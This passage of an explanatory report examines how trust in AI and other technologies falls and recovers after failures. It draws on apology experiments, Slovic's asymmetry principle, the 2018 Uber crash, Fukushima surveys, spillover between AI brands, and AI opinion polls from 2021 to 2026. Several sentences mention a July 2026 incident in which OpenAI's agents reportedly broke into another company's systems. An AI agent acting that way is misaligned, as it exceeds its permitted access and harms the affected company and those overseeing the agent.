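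Each of these choices explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in trust. The chatbot also made amends to every group, so the size of the overall recovery is little evidence of what caused it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that no wording quickly undoes the damage, but weaker evidence about which wording is best.

A human-like chatbot doctor that blamed the patient and offered comfort had the highest average, 4.38. Its script included the sentence "I'll always be here with you, supporting and protecting your health," a promise no chatbot can guarantee to keep. A deployer that chose messages only by how much trust they restored would pick this one, although it does little to help a patient decide whether to believe the next answer.

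Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested an explanation that contained useful information. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot that, halfway through, did not come when they called. It told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. In both versions it came back after 30 seconds and worked normally from then on.

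On a scale from 1 to 10, trust dropped from 8.11 to 4.26 without the explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game it had risen to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. The group that saw only good conduct after the refusal therefore regained about half of the lost trust, while the group that also received an explanation regained nearly all of it. Each group had only 19 people, so these shares are rough, but the difference in final trust between the groups was statistically significant.

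The firefighting robot's explanation helped even though the robot had made a choice, like the guide that took the quickest route. This is probably because participants could accept saving a bystander as a good reason for leaving them on their own, but were less willing to accept saving time as a reason for leading them past explosives. An explanation lets people judge the reason, so it can't be relied on to raise trust. The benefit in the firefighting game also took several minutes to appear. A company that measured customers' reactions on the day it published an explanation might wrongly conclude that the explanation had been useless.

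### What a deployer should do after a failure

A deployer should begin by establishing the facts. The accountancy experiments support this indirectly, since both a denial that proved false and an apology for cheating that never happened damaged trust. The job candidate in those experiments knew what she had done, but a hospital that deploys an AI system may need its supplier's records to find out why the system ranked a patient wrongly. In the meantime, it can tell people what it knows, what it is checking and when it will report back. This advice is an inference, because Ferrin and colleagues tested a flat refusal to answer rather than a statement like this. Whether to announce a failure that nobody outside has noticed is a separate question.

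It should then admit what is true. For honest mistakes, experiments with people support this well, and the medical chatbot experiment supports it weakly. Admitting a dishonest act often reduces trust in the short run, but it should still do so because the people affected are entitled to know.

The deployer should then explain the cause. In both Kox's and Webb's experiments, the content of the explanation mattered. If the failure followed from a deliberate trade-off, the deployer should name the trade-off and say who made it, even though some customers will think worse of the deployer. Based on Kox's evidence, calling the choice an error would probably restore more trust, but customers would then be trusting the deployer because of a false explanation.

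Experiments give only partial support for the idea that fixing a fault restores trust. Trust recovered when the firefighting robot went back to helping, and investors in Han and Ko's experiment regained trust after another round of good advice, with or without an explanation. But none of these researchers compared a fault that someone had repaired with one that simply did not recur. Kim and colleagues suggested testing remedies that only organisations can use, such as new rules or oversight committees. It seems reasonable to infer that a fix will restore more trust if customers can check it, for example by rerunning the cases that failed.

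Finally, a deployer should promise only what it can keep, because a broken promise can add to the damage, as it did for Nesset and colleagues' robot. The chief executive in Singapore persuaded employees to accept a pay cut partly through a promise he could not keep. No reply raised his perceived integrity above 2.81 if he had known this when he made the promise, whereas an apology brought it to 4.70 if he had not. Even in the second case, he could have avoided the problem by reading his contract first.

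"This will never happen again" is an especially risky promise about AI. Suppose a system handles 10,000 queries a day and answers one in a thousand wrongly. Even if engineers halve the error rate, it will still give about five wrong answers on the first day. A deployer can keep a promise that staff will review every answer about medication until the end of the month, and customers can find out whether it did. No experiment described here compared these two kinds of promise, so the advice to prefer the second rests on the harm done by broken promises and on arithmetic.

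### Denials that are effective and false

A cynical manager could read these results as a case for lying. When a company is accused of dishonesty and the evidence is incomplete, denying it works better than confessing, and some companies will never be caught.

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a job candidate's denial that she had cheated raised participants' willingness to hire her by 0.88 points if no ruling followed, and lowered it by 1.25 points if the board found her guilty. On those figures, a guilty candidate who cared only about getting the job would gain on average by lying if the chance of discovery was below about 41 per cent. This calculation is rough because it combines two experiments with different participants, but it is enough to show that the argument against false denials can't depend on their always failing.

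The main argument against false denials is that they are morally wrong. A patient who is falsely told that a medical system worked properly may not seek a second opinion, and a hospital told the same may leave the system running. The experiments measure only the effect on the reputation of the accused, not the harm to people who act on the lie. Fuoli and colleagues, whose results are the most favourable to denial, also hold that companies should never lie to the people who depend on them.

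The manager's calculation also fails for honest mistakes, the most common kind of AI failure. After an honest mistake, a denial did worse than an apology even when no ruling followed. An AI company can also be found out in more ways than a job candidate, because its engineers know what happened, its logs record it, and the fault may recur for other customers. If the truth emerges, the company will have lied about an error that would have reduced trust only a little, and people may judge it as harshly as they judged the accountant who admitted to cheating.

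## How people react to news of accidents and scandals

Most people who hear that an AI system has killed someone, or that its developer hid a fault, have never used the system and learn about it from the news. Researchers study their reactions mainly through surveys. After real accidents, opinion usually worsens at once, by a few to about 15 percentage points. How long the damage lasts varies much more. One survey found that trust in self-driving cars recovered within about a month of a death in 2018, while more than half of Japanese respondents still distrusted the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant five years after its meltdowns. Bad news about one company can also lower people's opinion of a whole technology.

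### Slovic's asymmetry principle

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, gave four reasons why trust is easier to destroy than to create:

- Bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while good management consists of many uneventful days that nobody reports.
- People give bad events more weight than good ones.
- People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news.
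- Distrust sustains itself. People who distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds, and they interpret its later conduct in the light of their distrust.

Slovic asked 103 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly each of 45 hypothetical news events about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its management. When the news was that people living nearby had worse health than average, 50.0 per cent of the students gave it a 6 or 7, compared with only 18.3 per cent when the news was that they had better health.

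These two events aren't equally informative, even though they seem like opposites. A leaking plant can make its neighbours ill, but a well-run plant does not make them healthier than other people. Good health nearby is therefore weak evidence of good management, and someone who followed Bayes' rule would also react more to the bad news. The result supports the asymmetry principle but does not show that people are biased. Slovic did not think they were, and he rejected the idea that public ignorance or irrationality causes conflicts over risk.

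The strongest positive event was a citizens' board with the power to close the plant, which 38.4 per cent of Slovic's students rated 6 or 7. That is twice the figure for good health, though below the figure for bad health. Such a board partly replaces trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, because neighbours who can close a plant are less vulnerable to its managers. The promise is also hard for a company to fake, since managers who knew their plant was dangerous would have good reason to refuse. An AI developer could offer something similar by giving an outside body the power to stop a release, but the students rated only events at a nuclear plant.

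### How earlier trust shapes the reaction

In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people's reactions to news about an industry depend a good deal on what they thought beforehand. They ran two surveys about news events in the nuclear power and food industries. People who already distrusted the industry reported less trust than others after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, distrusting people also saw good news as less positive than trusting people did, and they found bad news more informative than good. These results count against the idea that one event can easily destroy trust, because if it could, people's earlier views would matter little.

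Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Like Slovic, they found that negative events had more impact than positive ones, but they also emphasised prior beliefs. Someone who thinks modified food is dangerous may take a bad report as confirmation and dismiss a good one. A sample with many sceptics could therefore show a strong asymmetry on average, even if supporters reacted about equally to both kinds of report. The disbelievers in Chung and Yang's experiment had a similar effect on the average.

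Slovic's students read every invented event and had no reason to doubt any of them. Real bad news is more visible and comes from more credible sources, so the asymmetry could be larger outside the study. It could also be smaller, because the students gave each event their full attention and rated it immediately, while many people miss a real story or soon forget it.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian on a public road. Five days later, a Tesla crashed in California while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on, killing the driver.

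The survey in *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) began about two weeks before the Uber crash and ran until the end of April, with 1,409 responses from American adults. Trust, acceptance, perceived safety and people's general impression of automated vehicles all fell significantly after the crash. Trust, acceptance and general impression had recovered after about a month, but perceived safety was still below its earlier level when the survey ended.

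Few studies of a real AI failure can show so precisely when trust recovered. But different people answered before and after the crash, and the evidence of recovery comes from those who answered in the last two weeks. The study could have missed a small but lasting loss of trust.

Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) found that the proportion of American adults who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36 per cent in January 2018 to 50 per cent by the beginning of April. Only 60 per cent of respondents had heard at least some news about the Uber crash. If they account for the whole change, the proportion who considered the cars less safe rose by about 23 points among them. A national average can therefore understate how strongly the news affected those who heard it.

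AAA, an American federation of motor clubs, has polled people for years about whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) gives the results up to April 2018, and AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) adds those from January 2019. The later figures come from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

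| Poll | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The ten-point rise after the crash is too large to be chance alone, because each poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Most of the rise was still there in January 2019. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, so the December figure may have been unusually low. Fear also rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than it did after Herzberg's death. The polls on either side of the crash don't show how much fear changes at other times.

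The long series is also hard to interpret because AAA may have changed how it offered the "unsure" answer, which only 7 per cent chose in April 2018, compared with 25 per cent in 2024. Opinion looks steadier over a shorter period. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022) describes the changes in attitudes between 2018 and 2020 as marginal.

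AAA's figures seem to contradict the quick recovery that Tapiro and colleagues found, perhaps because the surveys asked different questions. Fear of riding is closer to perceived safety, which did not recover in Tapiro and colleagues' survey either. A person may trust the engineers again and accept tests on public roads but still refuse to ride in the car.

Korosec reports that the share of millennial drivers who were afraid rose from 49 to 64 per cent, the largest increase of any generation. Millennials were less afraid than the average driver both before and after the crash. The Beta calculation in the theory section predicts this pattern, but the samples for single generations are small.

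An earlier death, of a Tesla driver using the car's self-driving technology in 2016, had much less effect. A survey by the consultancy AlixPartners found that interest in self-driving cars fell by only about three points after the news, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten (Fortune, 2016). People may have judged the two deaths differently because the Tesla driver had chosen to use the system and Herzberg had not. The surveys also asked different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

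Much of the public's unease predates any of this news. Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* reports that 56 per cent of adults said in May 2017 that they would not want to ride in a driverless car. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 71 per cent of adults would still be uncomfortable in one. Of the few who have ridden in one, 40 per cent would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. This gap may exist because riding reassures people or because nervous people stay away. If riding does reassure people, those who avoid the cars miss the experience that could change their minds, as Slovic's fourth reason implies.

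### Fukushima in Switzerland, Britain and Japan

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident didn't involve AI, but researchers surveyed some of the same people before and after it, which makes it easier to tell who changed their minds.

In *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly after it. Trust fell, but people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterward. In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) followed 463 people for another half year. Acceptance fell moderately on average, and individual attitudes were fairly stable.

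This supports Cvetkovich and colleagues, though the better evidence that trust survived is the moderate average change, not the strong link between earlier and later answers. The link means that the most trusting people before the accident were mostly still the most trusting afterwards, not that they trusted as much as before. It would be perfect even if everyone's trust had fallen by two points.

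A separate yearly poll of about 700 Swiss citizens asked how much they worried about radioactive contamination, on a scale from 1 to 10. According to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016), the average had stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 for years, then rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011, an increase of about 7 per cent of the scale. In the paper's own surveys from 2012 to 2014, opinion of nuclear energy became only slightly more positive.

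The political change was much larger than the change in average worry. A month before the accident, 51.2 per cent of voters in the canton of Bern had backed a new nuclear plant. After the accident, Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power. A majority as thin as Bern's can disappear if two voters in a hundred change sides, so a small shift in opinion can change a country's policy.

In Japan, public trust was low before the Fukushima accident. Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, found that the share of people who thought the rules for nuclear power were sufficient fell by about half, from 19 per cent in January 2007 to 9 per cent in July 2011. Several earlier accidents, one of which killed two workers at a uranium plant, had probably already reduced trust. Japan therefore seems to have had both gradual erosion and a threshold event.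 But the surveys were more than four years apart, and radioactive water leaked from another plant later in 2007, so Fukushima may not account for the whole drop.

British support for nuclear power did not collapse after the accident. The proportion who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17 per cent in 2010 to 23 per cent in 2011, though the rise may be due to a change of method, because interviewers visited people at home in 2010 and the 2011 survey was online.

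*Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022) compares Japanese surveys from 2010, 2013 and 2016, before and after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Outside the disaster region, the share of people strongly opposed to building more nuclear plants rose from 8 per cent to 24.2 per cent and then fell to 17.9 per cent. Concern about nuclear safety fell by almost 12 points between 2013 and 2016. Distrust of the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), declined more slowly, and about 54 per cent of respondents still distrusted it in 2016. The paper describes the accident's effect on perceived risk as short-term, which fits the results for concern better than those for trust. The 2010 survey had no question about trust in TEPCO, so the surveys can't show how much of the distrust was new.

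Distrust may have lasted because two inquiries concluded that the disaster was man-made, that its direct causes were foreseeable, and that the operator and regulators had not met basic safety requirements. People who accept these findings have reason to doubt the operator's good will and integrity as well as its competence. The reasoning in the theory section implies that a few years without another accident would do little to remove such doubts. The surveys did not test this explanation.

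People can also regain some trust but become less tolerant of accidents, a change that a poll about trust alone would miss. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports that trust and acceptance in one part of China had partly recovered three years after Fukushima, but people tolerated serious nuclear incidents much less than before, and more of them opposed a plant in their own city.

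### How a local event becomes a general one

Few of the people in these surveys saw the accident themselves. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to explain how news of an event spreads and why some events that experts consider minor cause a large reaction. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen or weaken a signal.

News of an accident or scandal reaches people through scientists, companies, public agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends, who each notice part of what happened, interpret it and pass on their version. The news has a stronger effect when it gets heavy coverage, when experts disagree in public, and when it includes dramatic details or powerful symbols. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the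 reactor within two days increased fear around the world.

People then decide what the event means. Groups already in conflict over a technology use the event as an argument, recruit supporters and harden their positions. Campaigners who oppose the technology as a whole have a reason to present one company's accident as typical. People also judge what the event implies about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause far more alarm if people conclude that nobody controls the technology. When an official resigns for reasons of conscience, people may infer that managers are hiding something, even if there has been no accident.

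The consequences of an accident spread from the victims to the company, then to its industry and sometimes to other technologies. The radiation released at Three Mile Island will probably kill nobody, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and brought stricter rules and stronger opposition to the whole nuclear industry. The reaction can also create new dangers. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. A hospital could make a similar mistake by switching off its patient-ranking system overnight with no trained staff to replace it.

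Signals of risk can also weaken. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking and indoor radon, which harm many people but attracted relatively little public concern. Everyday AI errors are likely to attract little attention too, so people who depend on the news hear mostly about rare, dramatic failures.

News coverage does not fully determine public opinion. After Fukushima, the tone of two leading Swiss newspapers on nuclear power changed from neutral to rather negative. Within a year, they were writing about its benefits almost as much as before, according to Kristiansen and colleagues. But public opinion improved only slightly in the following two years.

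Kasperson and colleagues present their account as a framework, not yet a theory that can predict which events will spread. This is a serious limitation because the framework allows signals to become either stronger or weaker, so it can fit almost any reaction after the fact. It is more useful as a list of things to check, such as who reported an accident and what they left out.

### Judging every AI system by one

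After the autonomous vehicle crashes of March 2018, the reputation of self-driving technology suffered more on Twitter than Uber's did. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, analysed over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. Negative tweets about the technology rose from 14 to 46 per cent of the total, and negative tweets about Uber from 19 to 30 per cent.

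These figures probably exaggerate the spillover. Many tweets about Uber concern ordinary taxi rides, while almost anyone who mentioned self-driving cars that month would have had the crashes in mind. A factual tweet about a death also contains negative words, whatever its writer thinks of the technology.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides firmer, experimental evidence from 13 studies, with 3,724 people, of reactions to failures in public services such as benefits and law enforcement. People generalised more broadly from a failure by an AI system than from a failure by a human. News that an AI system wrongly refused a disabled person's benefits is thus more likely to make people doubt other AI systems than the same news about an official is to make them doubt other officials. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as an outgroup,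 a group they don't belong to and whose members seem much alike.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found that an immoral act by one AI can make people think worse of other AIs. In their first experiment, 720 people judged a chatbot or a human assistant that had behaved immorally. They thought worse of both the wrongdoer and its group (chatbots or human assistants). In a second experiment, the researchers named the wrongdoer and described it simply as an AI or a human. People still thought worse of other AIs, but no longer of other humans.

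Both papers found that blame spreads from one AI system to others more than it spreads from one person to others, and Longoni and colleagues ran enough studies that a chance result is unlikely. But Manoli and colleagues asked how moral the other AIs were and whether they deserved moral concern, not whether people would depend on them. Participants in such experiments also react to a single story. A person who uses one assistant every day has other evidence about it, and may not abandon it when a stranger's chatbot misbehaves.

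Spillover can reach an unrelated problem. In 2013, about half of the respondents in *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* said that the Japanese government's handling of Fukushima had increased their sense of the risks of climate change. By 2016, about 30 per cent said so. The question itself linked the two subjects, which may have prompted some people to make a new connection.

### When blame stays with one company

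Whether spillover is a mistake depends on what caused the failure. Suppose two banks use the same AI model to answer customers, and one bank's assistant quotes a fee that doesn't exist. If the model is at fault, the other bank's customers have good reason to worry. They have much less reason if the first bank gave its assistant an outdated price list. Few customers know which model their bank uses, so they can't easily tell these cases apart.

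People are less likely to blame a whole technology for an accident if they think the cause was local. Poortinga and Aoyagi suggest that many people in Britain saw Fukushima as the result of an earthquake and a tsunami, which they did not expect at home. They cite research after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in which people's attitudes to nuclear power were closely related to whether they blamed that reactor and its operation or nuclear technology in general. It is unclear which caused the other, because supporters of nuclear power may prefer a local explanation. Local explanations can also be wrong, and the inquiries into Fukushima blamed human failures that could occur in any country.

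People can also limit their distrust to the faulty product more easily if they can tell products apart, as the operators Lee and See describe could. Cheese buyers in the 1980s lacked this ability when Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or over bacterial contamination. French producers at first welcomed their rivals' misfortune, but Kasperson and colleagues report that worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 per cent.

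In 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, while Tesla was selling a driver-assistance system to the public, but an industry advocate told Morning Consult that people often "just lumped together" all such vehicles. A company that wants to avoid blame for a competitor's accident has to show a difference that outsiders can check, such as an independent test for the fault that caused the accident. Announcing that its own product is safe is unlikely to be enough, because the competitor probably said the same.

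When a developer is caught hiding a fault, people may also become suspicious of its competitors, even though a cover-up, unlike a technical fault, is a choice made by particular managers that those competitors did not make. People learn that a company in this industry was able to hide a fault, and they may wonder what others are hiding. The spillover experiments tested failures and immoral acts by AI systems themselves, so they don't show how far distrust spreads when a developer lies.

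## Opinion polls and usage figures from 2021 to 2026

Polls that repeat a question for years can show whether a change in opinion lasts, which surveys taken around one accident rarely run long enough to do. In the United States, concern about AI rose sharply once, between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the national average has barely moved since. Trust in AI companies rose during most of 2025 and then slipped, while chatbot use kept growing. None of the series described here has comparable readings from before and after July 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

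### One rise in concern, then a plateau

Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
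| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern grew by 15 points over the whole period, 14 of them between the second and third surveys. The small changes since then could easily be due to chance.

Pew Research Center (2026) kept the same question wording and interview method during the jump, so a change in either can't explain it. The wording was different only in 2021, and the surveys ran entirely online until June 2024.

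An international poll shows nearly the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, includes results from the polling company Ipsos. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then was 50 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. Ipsos has changed its list of countries over time, so its series is less exact than Pew's. Still, two pollsters with different questions and samples are unlikely to have both found this jump by accident, and its cause is unlikely to have been purely American.

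The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Pew's December survey began 12 days later and found almost no change, so the release did not immediately raise concern. Over the next eight months, chatbots became front-page news and prominent researchers signed public warnings about AI. Most Americans followed this secondhand. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18 per cent of adults said in 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT.

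The timing fits this explanation, but Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the warnings. They also can't show how suddenly concern rose. It could have jumped in one week of March 2023 or climbed by about two points a month. No single AI failure from those months stands out as the Uber crash did in 2018, so people may have been noticing a technology for the first time more than losing trust in it.

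Pew's question is about concern, and a person can be concerned about AI because it works well. In June 2026, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Someone who expects a program to replace them presumably thinks it is competent. The 2023 jump in concern is therefore weak evidence about trust. The 2026 survey ended on 28 June, so it provides no evidence about the July incident.

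### Trust in the companies

Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages the answers for ten AI brands. Net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

Trust declined gradually, beginning during a run of bad news that included layoffs blamed on AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. That looks more like erosion than a threshold event. But trust in April 2026 was still higher than at the start of 2025.

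Some of the decline may not be lost trust. On average, 58 per cent of Americans had no opinion of a given AI brand. If people hear of a company for the first time and dislike what they hear, its net trust falls even though nobody has stopped trusting it. A separate question avoids this problem by asking about AI in general. The share of Americans who said they did not trust AI at all rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026. The later poll had about 1,000 respondents, so the nine-point rise is probably too large to be chance, but little can be inferred from two readings about how the share changed between them.

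Net trust in Google's Gemini rose 6 points in the year to April 2026, while net trust in OpenAI fell 2.2 points and in Elon Musk's xAI 5.5. The spillover experiments found that one system's failure can hurt the reputation of others, but Gemini's rise suggests that this effect has limits when people know the brands. Over the same year, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose by 4.6 points in Britain, 8.2 in Brazil and 9.9 in India. News of OpenAI's troubles reached all six countries, so the news alone can't explain the difference.

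Other measures have hardly changed. In the Ipsos poll, the share of people who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data was 50 per cent in 2023, 47 per cent in 2024 and 48 per cent in 2025. Ipsos has no earlier figure for this question, so it is unclear whether this trust fell when nervousness jumped.

Polls disagree partly because they ask about trust in different things. Morning Consult found that Americans' net trust in ChatGPT was 18 points, about twice their net trust in its developer, OpenAI. Differences between age groups also depend on the question. Gen Z had the lowest net trust in AI brands to do the right thing, at 4.1 points, compared with 17.7 for millennials. But in the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation in Chicago, 55 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 expressed at least some trust in the information AI provides, compared with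 42 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. Young people may doubt the companies' integrity more than the products' competence. However, NORC's figures for single age groups are rough because it interviewed only 1,090 people of all ages.

### Polls taken after July 2026

The polls taken since July are unfavourable to AI companies, but each was taken only once. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August survey for the broadcaster CNBC of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. Asked whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, 69 per cent said they did not trust Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared with 71 per cent for Mark Zuckerberg and 70 per cent for Elon Musk. If the July incident had done special damage to OpenAI, one might expect more distrust of Altman than of the other two, but the figures were similar. This is only weak evidence that it did no special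 damage, because Zuckerberg and Musk were well known and controversial for other reasons.

In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI firms, though they viewed tobacco and gambling firms much more negatively. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share with a negative opinion of AI firms at three in five. Morning Consult had found that ChatGPT's reputation in Britain was improving up to April. Opinion may have turned over the summer, but it is just as possible that people like the product and dislike the industry.

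By November, journalists were writing about a collapse in trust. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, argues that safety scares, political defeats, falling share prices and executive scandals had combined into a "trust collapse" faster than the one social media companies went through. The evidence comes from events and behaviour, such as voters opposing data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures and Nvidia's shares losing nearly a quarter of their value after reports about its chief executive.

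None of this shows that the public's trust collapsed after July. People may vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills, and investors sell shares when they expect lower profits. Half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI three years before these votes. Voters can also only answer yes or no, so the result is the same whether 55 per cent of a town has disliked AI for years or changed their minds last month. Morning Consult's daily surveys could settle whether trust collapsed, since they cover the weeks before and after the incident, but Laughlin's report came out in May, before it happened.

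### The gap between use and trust

In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Pew changed the question, but the old version counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot, so the new wording probably did not cause the increase. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 59 per cent of respondents in the 2026 survey had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly.

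Because these two figures add up to 108 per cent, at least 8 per cent of adults both use chatbots and lack confidence in the companies. The real overlap is probably much larger, but on these figures alone, five out of six chatbot users could have confidence in the companies, with nearly all of the distrust coming from people who don't use chatbots. People often cite the two figures together as proof that Americans use what they don't trust, but the figures don't establish that for most users.

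In NORC's November 2025 data, 80 per cent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 56 per cent of occasional users and 20 per cent of people who never used it. NORC takes this as a sign that use and trust reinforce each other. The gap could also arise because people who distrust AI never start using it or stop. If disappointed users stop, they are counted as non-users, and trust among the remaining users looks high even while people are leaving.

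Software developers are a clearer case of people using something they doubt. Trent's blog post *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (2026) cites surveys in which 46 per cent of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up sharply from a year earlier, while AI use was growing. The post is a secondhand source, but the result fits the reservations about Copilot expressed by the students in Shah and colleagues' study. Developers can run code to see whether it works, so doubts about accuracy give them a reason to test the output, and a reason to stop using the tool only if testing takes too long.

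### Why people keep using what they distrust

Much chatbot use carries little risk. In Pew's survey, 42 per cent of adults used chatbots to search for information and 25 per cent for entertainment, while 10 per cent used them for emotional support. Modest trust can be enough for low-stakes tasks, as Mayer and colleagues would predict. But 20 per cent of adults had asked a chatbot for medical advice, so low stakes only partly explain why people use chatbots they trust only modestly.

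Usefulness also helps explain why people use AI despite low trust. Thirty per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said they hurt it. People also believe they can handle the tools themselves. When Morning Consult asked whom Americans trusted to use AI responsibly, "yourself" scored plus 16 points and AI companies scored minus 14. Someone who expects to catch a tool's errors doesn't need much trust in the company that makes it, but people who overestimate their ability to spot errors will rely on the tool too much.

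Employers make some of the decisions about whether people use AI. NORC found that the share of Americans who never used AI at work fell from 58 to 45 per cent between April and November 2025, and it links the change to employers introducing the tools. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which Stanford HAI summarises, found that about half of employees in most North American and European countries used AI regularly at work, while 40 to 48 per cent trusted it. Some of the difference is presumably due to employees who use AI but would rather not.

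Some AI products reach people who did not choose them. Sixty per cent of American adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the share who used chatbots. To avoid the summaries, a person has to scroll past them every time or change search engine. In Morning Consult's May poll, 23 per cent of Americans agreed that AI companies were forcing their products on consumers.

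None of these polls measures habit, which could affect how usage responds to a loss of trust. In Gao and Lee's model, operators need much more trust to resume using a system than to keep using it. If chatbot users are similar, trust in a country with many existing users could fall a fair amount before usage did, and the users who then stopped could be hard to win back.

About half of American adults don't use chatbots. When Gottfried and colleagues asked these non-users why, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. Low use in this group is mostly not a sign that AI companies betrayed anyone's trust, and better conduct by the companies may not change it much.

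### What usage figures miss after a scandal

If a scandal makes customers leave, usage data should in principle show it within days, much sooner than a yearly poll. The totals that companies and analysts publish are less helpful, because a monthly total usually counts everyone who opened the app at least once that month, even those who now use it for very little. For example, Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports that, according to the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower, ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users faster than any app before it.

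The bad news of late 2025 did not visibly reduce national chatbot use. Morning Consult's measure of use rose from 31 per cent of adults in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026, while net trust was falling. This doesn't rule out sudden departures from one company, because someone who switches to another chatbot still counts as a user.

Counts of people deleting an app are more direct, but they can make a small loss look large. Suppose an app with 100 million users normally loses 100,000 a day, and a scandal triples this for three days. A newspaper could truthfully report that deletions had tripled, but the additional loss would be 600,000 people, or 0.6 per cent of users, and new sign-ups might make up for it within a week or two. The scandal would still have been a threshold event for those 600,000 people. To learn how long the effect lasted, someone would have to find out how many of them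 came back, and how many other customers kept the app but used it less. The national polls don't follow people in this way, so they can't show whether a boycott lasts a week or a year.

### Losses that an average hides

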